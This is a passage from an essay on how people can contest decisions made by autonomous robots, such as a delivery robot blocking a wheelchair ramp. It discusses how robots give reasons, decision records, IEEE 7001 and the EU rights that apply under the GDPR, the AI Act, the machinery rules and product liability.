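In a joint response to the paper, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) define artificial moral agents more broadly, as machines designed either to avoid unethical consequences or to behave ethically. The alcohol lock arguably fits the first description, though few people would call it a moral machine.

Arnold and colleagues reply to the charge that talk of norms lets designers avoid responsibility. They want robots to cite norms because this keeps the norms explicit and traceable in the design. They write that the purpose is neither to absolve the robot of blame nor to make it responsible.

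This reply works only if people can trace the rule to whoever set it. If a robot says "I must wait here," it sounds as though nobody made the rule, which is what the critics fear. A robot that stores who set each rule can instead say "My operator's rule is that I wait here," so the listener knows whose rule to dispute. The robot claims no ethical skill by saying this, so the proposed moratorium needn't apply to it.

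*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift in the literature towards answering to the people who are affected by a system and vulnerable to what it does. To those people, whether the robot is a moral agent matters less than whether they get a true answer and someone acts on it. The robot can give its reason and accept a correction to a fact, but the company has to defend the rules and make up for any harm.

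### When one robot speaks for a whole product line

When a robot gives a reason, it isn't always clear who "I" refers to. Arnold and Scheutz, in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, use the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between a *type*, a general kind, and a *token*, one instance of it. The word "the" is a type, and each "the" on a printed page is a token. A robot is a particular machine with its own history, but also a copy of a model that may run the same software everywhere.

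Arnold and Scheutz imagine a care robot that advises a resident to take a walk. The robot can give a general reason, because walking is good for circulation, or a personal one, because she didn't exercise yesterday. She may still ask, "Why do *you* think I should walk?" She wants to know whether this robot has noticed the threatening weather and remembered that she can't get too much sun, or whether every robot of its model would say the same.

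A doctor can show sincerity by telling a patient which specialist she would choose for her own child. A robot has no child or similar interests, so it can't honestly offer that assurance. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that it can instead explain what its designers built it to recommend, how it reached its conclusion, and what information and assumptions it used. They warn that too much detail could overwhelm people or make them distrust the robot.

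The difference also affects where a challenge should go. The robot can correct its own records if the resident disputes what it has stored about her. But if she disputes a priority that every robot of its model shares, someone at the company has to respond, because that priority is company policy.

Promises are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot tells a wheelchair user, "I won't stop here again." She will probably take this to cover all the company's robots, but if the robot has changed only its own map, another may stop on the same ramp. A more accurate statement would be, "I've marked this as a ramp and told the company, but the other robots still have the old map." The company shouldn't automatically copy every correction to every robot, because one false report could misdirect them all.

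Corrections can also disappear when a company replaces a robot. Arnold and Scheutz recommend passing on important information and history to the replacement, as far as this meets users' needs. The resident would then not have to explain about the sun again.

### Reaching a person who can change the outcome

When the robot can't resolve a challenge, the person who raised it needs a human who can. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the research on contestable AI and identified five features that a system should have. Their framework covers automated decisions in general, so the examples here apply it to a delivery robot.

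| Feature | Possible example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A separate system outside the company checks waiting places and flags disagreements for a person |
| Interactive control | A remote operator can move the robot, and a passer-by can tell it about a ramp |
| Explanations | The robot says why it stopped, and the company says why it thinks the rule is a good one |
| Human review | Someone who can change the decision responds to a complaint |
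| Tools for outside scrutiny | An access group can read the waiting rules and see how often robots block ramps |

Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for developing and running a system. Developers should anticipate harms before they build it, and let the people it will affect argue about its design. They should test it during development, monitor it after release, teach people about its limits, and support oversight by outside bodies. Alfrink and colleagues want people to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements, though they don't expect everyone to agree on every decision. They see disputes as a way to improve the system.

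A human reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision. A call-centre worker who can only apologise has neither, and a remote operator who can move the robot but not change its map can fix only the immediate problem. Reviewers also need information beyond what the system gave them, or they may repeat its mistake. People can be biased too, so the framework recommends comparing their decisions with fully automated ones.

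Alfrink and colleagues warn that appeals can put too much of the burden on the individual. They suggest letting people talk with the decision-maker in real time, letting others represent them, and helping people with the same complaint find each other. In Pittsburgh, a shared list of complaints might have shown whether Ackerman and Alisa Grishman had run into the same mapping error.

In the framework, as in Sarra's work, a machine can't handle a real contestation by itself, because computation can show only how it reached a decision, not why. The Nao robot at the edge of the table is a partial counterexample, because it changed its decision when a person said "I will catch you." But it would have had no way to consider an argument that its rules gave too much weight to minor damage. Robots could therefore handle disputes about facts and known exceptions, and pass objections to the rules on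 to a person.

Time is a harder problem because Alfrink and colleagues' framework assumes that human intervention isn't very urgent. They say it probably doesn't cover cases such as shared control of self-driving vehicles. By that standard, it probably doesn't cover someone stuck in the road either. They also acknowledge that the framework draws on a small set of papers, many of which describe measures that nobody has tested empirically.

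A delivery company would therefore need an urgent way to appeal and a slower one. The urgent one would connect the person in the road to an operator who can see through the robot's cameras and move it within seconds. The slower one would connect her to a reviewer who can correct the map or the rule and tell her what changed. She could start both by saying "Get me a person" or by pressing a large button with a raised symbol, which would help people who can't hear the robot or speak to it.

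### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer can't rely only on what the robot said, because its reason may have been unfaithful. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the time, so that someone can reproduce the decision. For a robot on a ramp, a useful record would include:

- its position, sensor readings and map version
- its rules, their ranking, and who set them
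- the action it chose and the alternatives it considered
- what the person said and how the software interpreted it
- the reason the robot gave and any change it then made

The reviewer can use this record to find out what went wrong. If the map showed level sidewalk, the robot had false information. If the map showed a ramp and the robot waited there anyway, the problem was probably a rule or its ranking. If the wheelchair user mentioned the ramp but the software recorded her remark as support for staying, the software misinterpreted what she said.

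In 2017, the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal state. Winfield also helped to develop IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets out levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, the system must explain its latest action when asked, and at a higher level it must explain what it would do in a situation the user describes.

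A city can use these levels as specific requirements before it permits delivery robots. But a robot could meet them all without ever changing a decision that someone challenged.

A recorder also creates a privacy problem, since a good record of a dispute includes the face and voice of someone who never agreed to deal with the robot. As a compromise, the robot could keep erasing its recent recordings unless someone challenges it or it causes an incident. The person in the recording would then need a way to get it before the company deletes it.

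### What people want to know

Even a complete record may not answer people's questions. *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (2025) reports on four focus groups with members of the public and professionals about autonomous systems in health, finance and the public sector. To find a system trustworthy, participants often needed answers about what it would do in future and how the organisation's values were built into it.

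A wheelchair user who finds a delivery robot blocking a ramp might want to know whether the ramp will be clear tomorrow, and whether the company puts its delivery times ahead of her access to the sidewalk. The robot's explanation, "My map marked this as level sidewalk," answers neither question. A reviewer could answer both by telling her what the company has changed and which rule now takes priority.

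The public and the professionals also differed on what counts as harm, and this could affect which complaints get a proper review. A delivery company that counts only collisions as incidents, for example, may dismiss a complaint from someone who was stuck behind a robot for three traffic-light cycles. The study also found a significant lack of clarity about what UK regulators expect, so people may not know where to appeal if a company rejects their complaint.

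The focus groups found answerability helpful in only some contexts. They are also better evidence about what makes a system trustworthy than about what people want during a dispute. For example, someone blocked by a robot may want it to move before they care about the organisation's values.

### What European law provides

European law gives people some rights to an explanation and human review, but most of these depend on the kind of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention,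 express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't include a right to have the decision changed.

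The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would keep Article 86's date but postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is unclear which systems the article would cover in the meantime. The date matters little for delivery robots, because Article 86 relies on a list of high-risk uses that includes areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not sidewalk deliveries.

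The rules on machinery apply to the robot as a product. In December 2026 these are still national laws based on a 2006 directive, and Regulation 2023/1230 replaces them on 20 January 2027. The new regulation will require some machines with self-evolving behavior to communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. This is close to the reason-giving that contestability needs, but the requirement does not extend to passers-by. These machines will also have to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that authorities can check that they comply with the rules.

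### A blocked ramp under these rules

Suppose a wheelchair user in an EU city is crossing a road when a delivery robot stops on the ramp ahead of her. She tells it to move, but it stays. After 40 seconds she climbs the curb beside it and damages a wheel. That evening she writes to the company.

| Rules | What they offer | Do they help her? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of some fully automated decisions | Probably not |
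| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of her personal data | Yes, if the robot's recordings identify her |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI | No |
| Machinery rules | Safety requirements for the robot | Indirectly, through the authorities |
| Product liability | Compensation for harm from a defective product | Possibly, for the wheel |

Article 22 fits her case badly. The robot stopped because of its map, not data about her, and a court might not consider a 40-second obstruction significant enough. The right to contest decisions based on a contract or consent also wouldn't apply, because she has no contract with the company and hasn't consented to anything.

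Her right to a copy of her data is more useful. The recording could show where the robot stopped and what she said to it. But the company normally has a month to reply, and can take two more for a complex request. The right covers only her personal data, not the robot's full decision record, so she may get the video without the map or the rule.

The damaged wheel gives her a separate claim. New EU rules on product liability cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. She would still have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The rules would not compensate her if she had only lost 40 seconds and missed a train.

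If the same company used software to decide which couriers to dismiss, the couriers would have a much stronger claim to an explanation and a human review. Employment decisions are on the AI Act's list, and losing a job is clearly a significant effect. A courier would also have a specific decision to dispute and time to dispute it.

None of these rights could have helped the wheelchair user while she was in the road. The machinery rules require the manufacturer's name and address on the robot, but a letter would have been too slow to get the ramp cleared. Under the new regulation, a person who supervises an autonomous mobile machine remotely must be able to stop it or bring it to a safe position. That person might have moved the robot in time if she had been able to call them.
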